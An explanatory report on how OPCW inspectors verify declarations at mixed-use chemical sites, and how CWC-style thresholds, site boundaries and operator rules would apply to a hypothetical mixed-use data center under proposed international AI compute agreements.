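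The OPCW completed 45 industry inspections in roughly the first ten weeks of 2026, about the pace it needs to reach 210 for the year. But the Director-General warned in March that the full plan might not be feasible unless conditions improved, citing worsening security and restrictions in several countries as well as higher travel costs.

A similar problem led to a dispute with China in 2022, when the Director-General said Chinese travel restrictions would prevent the OPCW from completing that year's inspection plan. China (2022) replied that it had always received more inspections than any other country and had been in close contact with the OPCW's staff.

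China's main concern is how the OPCW distributes inspections. China Daily counts 508 inspections of civilian industrial facilities there by the end of 2024, more than in any other country. China (2023) asked for reforms that wouldn't add to the burden on industry and for simpler procedures, especially for sequential inspections, which a team carries out back to back on one trip. China (2024) said that reform should promote a "reasonable and balanced distribution of the inspection resources". *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, November 2025) again called for reform of the inspection system.

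China's argument is reasonable if inspections are counted per country. Counted per site, though, the cap and the square-root rule favour countries with large chemical industries, because a site in a small country is more likely to be inspected. Both sides can cite the treaty, which calls for an equitable distribution of inspections but doesn't define "equitable".

Member states continued their talks in 2026. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that Morocco's ambassador, who coordinates consultations on industry issues, briefed the Council in March, but it doesn't describe any proposals. The figure of 241 for 2027 wasn't final, because member states had made the 2027 budget subject to a review during 2026. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft budget for 2027.

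A return to 241 would also make an existing shortage more obvious. According to the OPCW's assessment for 2022, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no unvisited OCPF sites left, and another 15 would soon join them. Only four or five would still have many. Because of the cap, five countries can receive at most a combined 100 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year. If the OPCW went back to 169 OCPF inspections with a fifth reserved for repeats, it would need 135 unvisited sites every year. Unless countries declared many new sites, it would have to reinspect more plants.

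## What can inspectors see at a mixed site, and what have they found?

Suppose the OPCW decides in July to inspect the mixed works described earlier, where Building 4 makes thiodiglycol only from January to March. The crew washed out the thiodiglycol months ago, so the inspectors will find the declared equipment making a dye ingredient. They will have to use records, the equipment itself and perhaps a few samples to work out what happened there in the winter.

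### From notice to briefing

For a Schedule 2 site like this one, the OPCW must give the government at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. British officials telephone the company as soon as they hear. According to National Authority CWC's *Verification*, Indian officials acknowledge the notice within an hour and send an advance team to help the company prepare. Obstructing or delaying an inspection is an offence under Indian law.

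The UK government tells companies to expect two to four inspectors, or up to six if the team plans to take samples. Officials meet the team at the airport, check passports and equipment, and read the mandate, which contains the Director-General's instructions for the visit. They have 12 hours to get the inspectors to the site, where staff brief them on it for at most three hours.

The briefing matters because inspectors arrive knowing little about a site's processes. The OPCW recommends that OCPF sites explain in the briefing whether each plant is dedicated or multipurpose and whether it works in batches. Their declarations omit this information, so inspectors learn how flexible a plant is only after its site has been drawn for inspection.

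The rules are stricter for Schedule 2 sites than for the others. The table also gives the average effort per inspection in 2024, calculated from totals in OPCW (2025). An inspector day is one inspector's work for one day.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 and OCPF |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the team reaches the site | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest inspection, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours |
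| Average effort in 2024 | 18 inspector days | 10 inspector days for Schedule 3, 8 for OCPF |
| Facility agreement (detailed inspection procedures for one site) | Within 90 days of the first inspection, unless both sides agree to do without | Only if the government asks for one |
| Aims | Check that activities match the declaration, that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons | Check that activities match the declaration and that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals |
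| Records that inspectors check | Three past years and the current one | One past year and the current one |
| Access beyond the declared plants | The government must grant it to clear up questions, within agreed limits | Both sides must agree how far it goes |

OCPF sites get the longest notice of an inspection, five days, even though the treaty covers them because their plants are flexible. That may be enough time to wash out a batch vessel and reconnect its pipes, so inspectors are unlikely to catch a forbidden reaction in progress. Removing every trace from the drains, waste tanks and paperwork would be harder. Member states nevertheless discussed longer notice periods during their 2024 consultations on industry inspections.

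### The declared plant and the rest of the site

Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, the inspection focuses on Building 4, the declared Schedule 2 plant. Inspectors may follow the process from the raw material store through the feed lines to the reaction vessels, and on to the product tanks and waste treatment. The list of areas in Part VII, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site prints it, includes only the "external aspect" of the vessels. Inspectors don't operate equipment, but they can ask staff to demonstrate a task, such as measuring stock.

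Inspectors might notice a pipe running from Building 4 to Building 9, which isn't in the declaration. They can ask where it goes and, if the answer leaves doubts, request access. The government has to grant it under the site's facility agreement or, if there isn't one, under the rules of managed access. These rules let a site shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' questions. For example, the company might cover a control panel in Building 9 and let one inspector follow the pipe to its end.

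Inspectors have weaker rights at OCPF sites. Under Part IX, they can request access to the rest of the site only to clear up ambiguities, and the government can manage access even to the declared plants. Inspectors can see records there if both sides agree it would help. If the same works declared only its dye ingredient, what inspectors could see of Building 9 would depend a good deal on how cooperative the company and government were.

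Many visits probably give inspectors more access than the treaty requires. The UK government tells companies to give inspectors full access, subject to confidentiality. It warns that inspectors typically ask to see control rooms, pilot plants, disused plants, workshops, laboratories, warehouses, first-aid rooms and security offices.

An inspection under one category doesn't check everything at a mixed site, however. Indian officials say that inspectors strictly limit their calculations to the products the inspection covers. A team inspecting the thiodiglycol in Building 4 would therefore not check the tonnage of phosgene from Building 7, though it would still look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

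### What the equipment and records reveal

Inspectors note what the vessels are made of, what temperatures and pressures they can withstand, and how many have a glass lining or special alloy to resist corrosion. They also look at vapour filters, gas detectors, fences and medical supplies. The UK government doesn't explain this list, but inspectors probably check these things because workers who make nerve agents need equipment that withstands harsh ingredients, and protection from the fumes. A pesticide plant may need much the same things, so these features justify asking questions but aren't evidence of a weapons programme.

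The main check on Building 4 is a mass balance, which compares the thiodiglycol that came in with what went out. Suppose the site began the year with 2 tonnes in stock and made 60. If it sold 45 tonnes, used 12 and lost 1 as waste, 4 tonnes should be left in the tank. If the tank holds only 1 tonne, the company has to explain the missing 3.

A company could hide the gap by recording false sales, so inspectors also compare the totals with batch sheets, purchases of raw materials, delivery notes and waste records. If the company bought enough raw materials for 80 tonnes, a declared output of 60 looks doubtful. To hide the other 20 tonnes, the company would have to falsify all these records consistently or keep that production out of its books entirely.

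At OCPF sites, inspectors verify only the total production of unlisted organic chemicals, which the state declares as a range. If a site makes 5,000 tonnes a year, an error of 20 tonnes wouldn't change the range.

At a mixed site, the most revealing document may be the complete list of chemicals that staff handle. The OPCW says inspectors generally request it at OCPF sites, to check for Schedule 1 chemicals and for other listed chemicals that the site should have declared. If the list includes a little thiodiglycol, the inspectors can ask for records to confirm that the amount is below the threshold. The list may also give them the names of products that never appear in any declaration, which helps verification but is a problem for a company that wants to keep a product secret.

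The OPCW also asks companies to identify any other firms inside the same boundary that aren't part of the site, so inspectors in an industrial park should at least know which neighbouring buildings their inspection doesn't cover.

### Samples that reveal only listed chemicals

Samples can reveal chemicals that a company has left out of its records. Site staff take the samples while inspectors and officials watch, and the inspection team normally analyses them on site or nearby. The team needs about 20 square metres of laboratory space, and its equipment may have to run overnight.

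Inspectors use a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and records the distinctive pattern of fragments that each compound produces. To protect trade secrets, they can run it in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the patterns with an OPCW database and displays only the matches. The display should show a trace of mustard gas but not Building 4's dye ingredient.

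But a poison missing from the database wouldn't show up either, even though the treaty bans it as a weapon. According to OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019), the Executive Council must approve new data, so the database could lag behind newly invented agents. False matches can also occur, and inspectors have to report how they ruled them out.

If on-site analysis isn't possible, the team can use a laboratory elsewhere in the country. Sending samples to one of the OPCW's designated laboratories abroad is a last resort and needs the government's agreement. US law has prohibited sending samples abroad since 1998, so inspectors there couldn't ask a foreign laboratory to resolve a disputed result.

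OPCW inspectors rarely take samples. They had done so in 113 industry inspections by the end of 2018, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. They took samples in 11 inspections in 2015, in none in 2021 or 2022, and in 6 of 200 in 2024. In 2018, two teams completed OCPF inspections, including sampling, within the 24-hour limit, so time alone doesn't explain the low numbers.

A positive result may also remain unexplained. In November 2018, OPCW inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in Barzah during a special inspection with much broader access than an industry visit allows. When they raised it again six years later, they still didn't get enough information to close the issue.

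### Trade secrets and the burden on companies

A company can remove unrelated papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a room. It can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a few items from a larger set. Suppose it has 40 folders of batch records that name its customers. The inspectors pick five, and staff black out the names before handing the folders over. If one folder contained falsified records, the inspectors would have a 12.5 per cent chance of picking it. If ten did, the chance of picking at least one would be 78 per cent. The method is therefore much better at catching widespread fraud than a single falsified folder.

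The UK government advises companies to use such measures sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion and lead to more questions. A company that restricts access still has to show in some other way that it complies.

The protection continues after the tour. Inspectors lock and seal their office whenever they leave it. They write a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the company can correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information before both sides sign the report. British officials then check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and aren't taking any documents without permission. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

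Inspections burden companies mainly by taking up staff time and disrupting work. Managers have to brief the team, find up to three years of records and escort inspectors around a working plant. This can take up to five days, including a day for the inspectors' report. Governments have raised the issue at the OPCW, for example in China's calls for reform and in objections to repeated visits.

The average Schedule 2 inspection shrank from about 23 inspector days in 2018 to 18 in 2024, and the average OCPF inspection from about 10 to 8. Report templates introduced in 2016 had already reduced the time teams spent on site. Smaller inspections help companies but give inspectors less time to find anything wrong.

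### How often are declarations wrong?

Small errors in declarations are very common. Inspectors recommended changes to future declarations after 180 of 241 industry inspections in 2018 and 108 of 200 in 2024. The OPCW records these errors under the heading "gather further information". They typically involve a wrong address, product code or number of plants. Even a small error can matter, because a wrong number of plants distorts an OCPF site's A15 score.

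More serious errors, such as omitting a plant that should have been declared or giving badly wrong production figures, count as an "issue requiring further attention". The company and its government then have to correct and resubmit the declaration.

The figures for 2012 to 2017 in the next table come from the OPCW's yearly summaries (OPCW 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018). The last column counts visits to sites that turned out not to qualify for inspection.

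| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with an issue requiring further attention | Visits to sites that didn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 219 | 19 | 5 |
| 2013 | 229 | At most 23 | 7 |
| 2014 | 241 | 22 | 8 |
| 2015 | 241 | 10 | 7 |
| 2016 | 241 | 19 | 4 |
| 2017 | 241 | 23 | 9 |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 | 5 |
| 2024 | 200 | 11 | 3 |

Roughly 4 to 10 per cent of inspections turned up serious errors. The OPCW's totals don't separate undeclared activity from wrong figures, so it is unclear how many of the 11 cases in 2024 involved undeclared activity. Inspectors also made three visits that year to sites that didn't qualify for inspection, down from 14 in 2010. All three were to OCPF sites and resulted from errors in declarations.

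The rate of serious errors also differs by category. In 2018, inspectors found them at 9 of 42 Schedule 2 sites but only 3 of 169 OCPF sites. OCPF companies report much less, and inspectors spend less time checking what they report, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that these companies are more careful.

The most serious finding is an "uncertainty". Inspectors may record one if they can't complete the mass balance because records are missing, or can't rule out Schedule 1 production because the site denied them access. According to the UK government, an uncertainty suggests to other member states that the inspected country isn't complying with the treaty. A British company responsible for one could face prosecution. The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2012, two across all types of inspection in 2013, and none at industrial sites in 2024.

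Individual countries can have cleaner records than the global figures suggest. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes five routine inspections in Britain, three of them at sites that make unlisted organic chemicals. One of the three included sampling, and none of the five left any issue unresolved.

Mismatches are far more common in trade declarations. For 2023, member states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the figures didn't match for 567 (70 per cent). Plant inspections can resolve few of these cases because the cause often lies outside the plant.

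### Late declarations

By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had filed their declarations for 2025, including six with nothing to declare. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 76 states filed on time the year before, including seven with nothing to declare. Only three states, Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore, had warned the OPCW of difficulties in meeting the 2026 deadline.

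Many late declarations eventually arrive. For 2024, 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline. Belgium and Iraq were a day late, while Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Punctuality seems to have declined slightly since 2018, when 75 of the 90 states with something to declare filed at least part of their declarations on time. For 2024, 69 of 90 did.

China, India, Germany, Japan and the United States all met the 2026 deadline, so the late declarations probably cover a small share of the world's chemical plants. Late declarations can still lead to wasted inspections, so the OPCW publishes lists of the states that have filed and offers help to those that struggle to file. Even so, Tonga's first declaration, due in July 2003, still hadn't arrived at the end of 2018.

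### Sites that nobody has declared

A successful inspection of Building 4 shows that the thiodiglycol figures fit the records and that the inspectors saw no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. Routine inspectors visit only declared sites, so the inspection can't rule out that the company or the government has an undeclared building elsewhere.

Syria shows how large this gap can be, although the problem there was a state weapons programme, not ordinary industry. After Syria joined the treaty in 2013, a special OPCW team examined its declaration for years. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six warfare agents that it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still unresolved.

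Much of the new information came only after Syria's government fell in December 2024 and the OPCW began visiting undeclared sites and interviewing former officials. In March 2026, the UN official Adedeji Ebo told the Security Council that more than a hundred sites beyond those Syria had declared may have been involved (transcript in Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations by then, and Ebo said in the same briefing that at least two of them could be sites Syria should have declared.

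The count of a hundred may be too high, since the OPCW hasn't confirmed what happened at most of these sites. But the case shows that a special team with years to work and wide access to known sites can still miss places a government wants to hide.

### The inspection no state has requested

For undeclared sites, the treaty relies on challenge inspections, which any member state can request under Article IX. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can't refuse the inspection, but it can use managed access to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

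The Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspectors and the government may then have to negotiate the boundary of the area, and the inspectors might not get inside until 108 hours after they land. A delay that long would give a cheating government more than four days to move equipment, although inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the area in the meantime. Once the inspection begins, it can last up to 84 hours, and the inspectors may work around the clock.

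States have never used this right, and the OPCW recorded no request in 2024. Member states have held practice exercises, and inspectors train in case a state makes a request.

This reluctance is understandable. The accusing state might have to reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim it had been cleared and might demand an inspection in return. In response to chemical attacks in Syria and Ukraine, governments have used other arrangements, such as fact-finding missions and technical assistance visits, which don't require one state to challenge another's facility.

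The long disuse of challenge inspections probably weakens them as a threat, because a government planning to cheat could reasonably doubt that anyone would request one. American law weakens the threat further by allowing the president to refuse an inspection that may endanger national security, which gives other states a reason to claim the same exception.

### Why have inspectors found so few violations?

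An optimistic explanation is that companies mostly obey the treaty and that inspections help to keep them compliant. The UK government describes verification as a way to build confidence and deter violations. On this view, the OPCW can succeed without catching anyone, as long as it makes declared plants risky places to make weapons. A government that wanted weapons would then have to build a secret plant with its own equipment, staff and supplies, which would take longer, cost more and give intelligence services more to notice.

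Inspectors also seem to check declarations carefully, since they have found many small errors, such as wrong product codes.

But companies that have made honest mistakes help inspectors find them, while a cheat would try to mislead the inspectors. Teams also announce their visits, rarely take samples and usually spend a day or less at OCPF sites. They visit only places that governments have declared, so a government with a secret programme would have little reason to put it where inspectors are likely to look.

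The number of inspections also limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose one in every thousand inspectable sites concealed weapons work and inspectors always recognised it when they visited. If they visited 200 sites at random in a year, they would still have an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing.

By the end of 2018, inspectors had visited 2,740 different industrial facilities. On the same assumptions, the chance of finding nothing at any of them would be only about 6 per cent, which makes a clean record over two decades much more reassuring. But if inspectors recognised concealed weapons work only one time in ten, the chance would rise to 76 per cent. How reassuring the record is therefore depends mostly on how well inspectors spot deliberate deception, and counts of wrong addresses and late forms are very weak evidence of that.

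## How would the thresholds and site boundaries apply to a mixed-use data center?

No treaty applies rules like the CWC's to data centers, but several researchers have drafted agreements that would, and in 2024 the US government proposed that US companies report their largest computing clusters. These proposals differ widely on how much hardware should trigger a declaration, and they cover buildings that house both AI accelerators and ordinary servers in much less detail.

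### What the proposals would have data centers declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an H100, a data-center GPU made by Nvidia.

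States would have to keep every set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

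The figure of 16 comes from the draft's ban on training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single arithmetic steps). Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical for someone trying to cheat.

Under the draft, states would "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips alongside other computers, because mixing them might make it harder to check what the chips are doing. But according to the commentary, operators often mix the two today, and separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed building. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data center and use it remotely.

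*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on much larger operations, which use thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into declared and undeclared uses. For declared uses, inspectors would check that a model came from the training run its developer described. For undeclared uses, they would check that all computing in known data centers has been accounted for and that nobody has hidden other data centers.

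Accounting for all of a site's computing resembles the mass balance at a thiodiglycol plant. A cluster's declared jobs should add up to roughly the number of operations it could have performed since, say, January. At a mixed-use site, some of those jobs will be weather simulations or video processing, and the total can be verified only if someone can check them too. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem in a separate appendix.

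In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues do not set a threshold. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, the rules would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. They think states couldn't verify rules on data-center computing today but probably could after five years of serious work.

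There is also a case against declaring data centers at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers requiring states to report every data center above about 5 megawatts. That would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that more than 80 per cent of data-center power went to work other than AI, so the rule would also cover many sites with no AI chips. AI's share has presumably grown since then, but the argument for tracking the chips instead still seems right.

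### What laws have asked for

In September 2024 BIS, the office that collects American chemical declarations, proposed a reporting rule for AI. According to its Federal Register notice (2024), the rule had two triggers. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with machines linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second.

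Companies would have reported every quarter, including anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

The rule set a threshold for clusters but none for sites. A cloud provider would have had to report a qualifying cluster even if ordinary servers filled the rest of the building. It would not have had to report fifty clusters below the threshold in one building if they were on separate networks, even if their combined computing power was greater.

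The rule doesn't seem to have got much further. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it as not finalised in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT equipment to report every year on matters such as energy and water use. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The threshold is an absolute quantity, as in the CWC, but it counts all IT equipment, so a bank's data center with no accelerators reports in the same way as an AI company's.

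Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that only four set a computing threshold. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, two of the four limit hardware speed: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits into H100s, each of which performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second.

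| Text | Hardware threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Declaration and monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 operations a second | 100 | Licence |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 operations a second | 10,000 | Prohibition |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 operations a second | 1,000 | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | Prohibition |
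| BIS's proposed rule | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | Quarterly reports |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 6,000, in large part because the texts have different purposes. BIS wanted to know what the largest American companies were doing, while Scher and colleagues want to make a secret training project impossible anywhere.

### An invented campus

To test the chemical rules on a concrete case, suppose a property company owns a campus with three halls. The numbers here are illustrative, and each accelerator counts as one H100-equivalent.

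| Hall | Who runs the machines | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hall 1 | One AI company, which leases the whole hall | 8,000 |
| Hall 2 | A cloud provider, which also has 20,000 ordinary servers there | 600 |
| Hall 3 | The AI company, in a locked section | 1,600 |
| Hall 3 | Thirty smaller firms with their own locked cages, none with more than 60 accelerators | 800 |
| Total | | 11,000 |

The cloud provider rents its machines to customers by the hour. The AI company is currently renting 500 of the 600 accelerators in Hall 2.

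Suppose also that an agreement requires a declaration above 1,000 H100-equivalents and allows routine inspections above 10,000. These thresholds are invented too, but the ratio of ten to one is the same as for Schedule 2 precursors such as thiodiglycol.

The published thresholds give very different results for this campus. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require all three halls to be declared. BIS's rule would require no report, because even the whole campus has only about a ninth of the computing speed that triggers one. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit the campus if it counted as a single facility, because it would be slightly over the limit.

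### Count the accelerators, not their share

The CWC's use of absolute quantities would also work well for data centers. A rule that exempted halls where accelerators make up less than 5 per cent of the machines would leave out Hall 2, where they make up about 3 per cent, and a hall with 5,000 accelerators among 200,000 servers. The same rule would require a declaration from a university department whose only machines are 20 accelerators.

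A small share of a data center's hardware can matter because accelerators are so powerful. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10^24 operations, 600 would take about 19 days, whether or not they share a site with 20,000 other servers. This assumes a suitable network and the same efficiency.

The unit of measurement is harder to carry over, because an accelerator's speed depends on the number format, while a tonne of thiodiglycol is the same everywhere. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. BIS's proposed text didn't name a format, so its threshold could have meant about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit or 50,000 at 8-bit. Scher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying the H100's speed in the 16-bit format, and add a separate limit on the chips' total memory.

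Someone also has to decide which chips count. The CWC can name its chemicals, but Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They therefore rely on capacity, so a group of chips counts if it could train or run AI and is fast enough, whatever the manufacturer calls it. As general-purpose chips improve, this definition could eventually cover some of the ordinary servers in Hall 2.

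Storage also needs a different rule. The CWC requires no plant declaration for chemicals that a company only stores. But if the AI company had 2,000 unused accelerators in crates, it would make little sense to ignore them, because the company could install them. A test based on possession, like BIS's, fits accelerators better than the CWC's test based on activity.

### A low threshold to declare and a higher one to inspect

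Two thresholds would work much as they do for chemicals. If Hall 1 were a separate site, the AI company would have to declare its 8,000 accelerators but wouldn't receive routine inspections. The authorities would still have a record of the hall in case it grew.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose requiring a licence above a lower threshold and prohibiting hardware above an upper one. Scher and colleagues use one hardware threshold for both declaring and monitoring, but suggest phasing it in. For example, data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30. A permanent gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds, as in the CWC, would be milder than any of these proposals.

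The two thresholds would work better for data centers in one respect. The CWC's inspection threshold depends on what a plant makes or plans to make, not on its capacity. The number of accelerators in a hall measures the hall's capacity, so a site couldn't stay below the inspection threshold just by leaving most of them idle.

False declarations would remain a problem. If the AI company had 12,000 accelerators and declared 9,600, the inspection that might reveal the difference would not take place. At a site with only accelerators, electricity bills could reveal the undeclared 2,400, because Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that each accelerator uses about 1 kilowatt. On a mixed-use campus, the company could more easily attribute the extra 2.4 megawatts to ordinary servers.

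### Campus, hall and cluster

The treaty's three levels have fairly obvious counterparts in a data center. The campus resembles a plant site, a hall resembles a plant, and a cluster (a set of accelerators networked to work on the same job) resembles a unit.

The CWC leaves units out of declarations because a batch plant's units change whenever the crew reconnects the hoses. Software can similarly divide a cluster's 8,000 accelerators into eight groups in the morning and use them all for one job at night. But the cables between the accelerators change much less often, so BIS defined its clusters by the network.

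BIS's definition covers machines that are "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C. A single fast link between Hall 1 and the AI company's section of Hall 3 would therefore combine their 8,000 and 1,600 accelerators into one cluster of 9,600. If the company replaced that link with a slower one, it would have two clusters again without moving any chips.

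This boundary would be weak even if nobody tried to exploit it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites Google DeepMind research in which developers trained large models with about a hundredth of the network capacity previously needed and got comparable results. If training depends less on fast links, the absence of those links is weaker evidence that two groups of computers are not working on the same training run.

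Scher and colleagues use a broader definition. They count chips together if the chips are in the same place, if the links between the machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the chips work on the same job. One of their examples is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s.

The definition doesn't mention ownership, which matters in Hall 3. If three of the smaller firms have eight accelerators each, none of them has a cluster above the threshold, but together they have 24 accelerators in one building. It isn't clear whether the combined total should count and, if it does, which of the firms would have to report it.

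The hall is probably the most useful unit to describe in a declaration, because its walls, power supplies and cooling stay in place for years and an inspector can locate it. The declaration could also include the speed of the fastest links within and between halls, which would show how easily the accelerators could work together.

### Who controls the site?

The phrase "one operational control" is already hard to interpret at a chemical works, and it would be harder on the campus. The property company controls the gates, electricity and cooling; the cloud provider controls the machines in Hall 2; and the AI company decides what most of those machines do. Each could reasonably claim that someone else was the operator.

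| "Operational control" belongs to | Totals on the campus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 11,000 in one site | The landlord declares everything, and the site is open to inspection |
| Whoever runs the machines, such as the cloud provider in Hall 2 | AI company 9,600; cloud provider 600; smaller firms 800 between them | Only the AI company declares, and it isn't open to inspection |
| The tenant or customer whose work runs on the machines | AI company 10,100; the cloud provider's other customers up to 100; smaller firms 800 between them | Only the AI company declares, and it is open to inspection |

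With the chips in the same rows, the definition alone determines whether inspectors can come and whether the cloud provider has to file anything.

Holding the landlord responsible would give the authorities a single contact and a stable boundary. But landlords often don't know what is inside a tenant's locked cage. Making the landlord responsible would also depart from the chemical rule, under which the owner of an industrial park doesn't become the operator of its tenants' plants by selling them steam.

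The company that runs the machines is the closest match to a chemical plant operator. It has the purchase records and serial numbers, and it can open the cage. BIS's rule seems to cover the same company, because the rule applied to whoever possessed the cluster. The weakness is that rented accelerators don't count toward the customer's total, so the AI company could keep its own fleet at 9,600 and rent as many more as it liked.

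Counting by customer solves that problem, and it comes closest to tracking what an agreement on AI would be meant to govern, which is who can train a large model. But customers change by the hour. If the AI company ended its rental on Friday, the campus would no longer be open to inspection on Saturday. A company could also rent through several accounts or resellers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would address this with "know your customer" checks, in which cloud providers find out who is asking for large amounts of computing and why.

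A workable rule would probably have to involve more than one of these parties. The operator of the machines could declare the hardware, and the cloud provider could report any customer that rents a large amount of it for a long time. The landlord could give the authorities a list of its tenants and each one's power use. That list would resemble the supplier and customer names that the UK government collects from chemical companies, and it could help officials find a firm that didn't know it had to declare.

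BIS's two triggers already worked partly this way. A company that rented a cluster for a huge training run would have had to report the run, while the cluster's owner reported the hardware. The same accelerators would appear in both reports, but under different headings, so nobody would count them twice.

### Adding up by hall, campus or company

Even if everyone agrees on who the operator is, the result depends on which accelerators go into the total. For the next table, suppose the AI company owns another 5,000 accelerators on a distant campus and the cloud provider has 29,400 more spread over 60 sites. Rented accelerators count toward their owner's total.

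| Total added by | Figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, whoever runs the machines | 8,000; 600; 2,400 | Halls 1 and 3 are declared, and none is open to inspection |
| Campus, whoever runs the machines | 11,000 | All three halls are declared and open to inspection |
| Owner, across all its sites | AI company 14,600; cloud provider 30,000 | Both companies are above the inspection threshold, and the 600 accelerators in Hall 2 count |

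Adding up accelerators by hall matches the American reading of the Schedule 3 rule, and adding them up by site matches the British one. The American reading is probably closer to the treaty's text, but it would be a poor choice for data centers. A company could put 950 accelerators in each of eleven halls and declare nothing, despite having 10,450 on one campus. Chemical companies could divide production between buildings in the same way, but accelerators in separate halls can work on the same model, while reactions in separate buildings don't combine into one bigger reaction.

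Under the CWC, whether a site must declare never depends on what the company produces at its other sites. One reason to add up computing capacity across sites is that training across distant data centers may become practical, as Harack and colleagues assume. The disadvantage is that the rules would then cover a great many small sites. Hall 2's 600 accelerators would be open to inspection because the cloud provider is large, while a rival with 900 accelerators in its only hall wouldn't even have to declare.

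A company total could instead work like the CWC's national totals. The cloud provider would report that it owns 30,000 accelerators without opening every site to inspection. If its declared sites held only 22,000, the authorities would know that the other 8,000 were in smaller halls and could ask about them.

Counting accelerators by campus instead of by hall still leaves open who files for the thirty small firms. They have only 800 accelerators in total, and the campus would have more than 10,000 without them. If the campus is the site, inspectors could visit the cage of a firm with eight accelerators because of what its neighbours own. An exemption for tenants below some small number would seem fair, as long as the landlord still reported the number of exempt accelerators.

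### Past and planned use

A Schedule 2 site stays in the system for three years after its last declarable campaign. This makes sense at a multipurpose plant, where the vessels that made thiodiglycol are still there after production ends. But if the AI company sells the 8,000 accelerators in Hall 1, most of the capability leaves with them, and only the empty hall and its good electricity supply remain.

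Chips moved out of a data hall still exist, however, whereas a chemical that a customer has reacted into plastic is gone. Knowing where the chips went is more useful than keeping the empty hall on a list, which is why Scher and colleagues want advance notice of transfers, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a record of each chip's owners and locations from the factory onwards. The CWC's plant declarations have no close equivalent to either measure.

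Past training runs are different, because the trained model remains after the chips are moved or reused. A declaration of activity would therefore need a look-back period even if a declaration of hardware didn't. BIS's rule had a modest version of this. After a company last reported something, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

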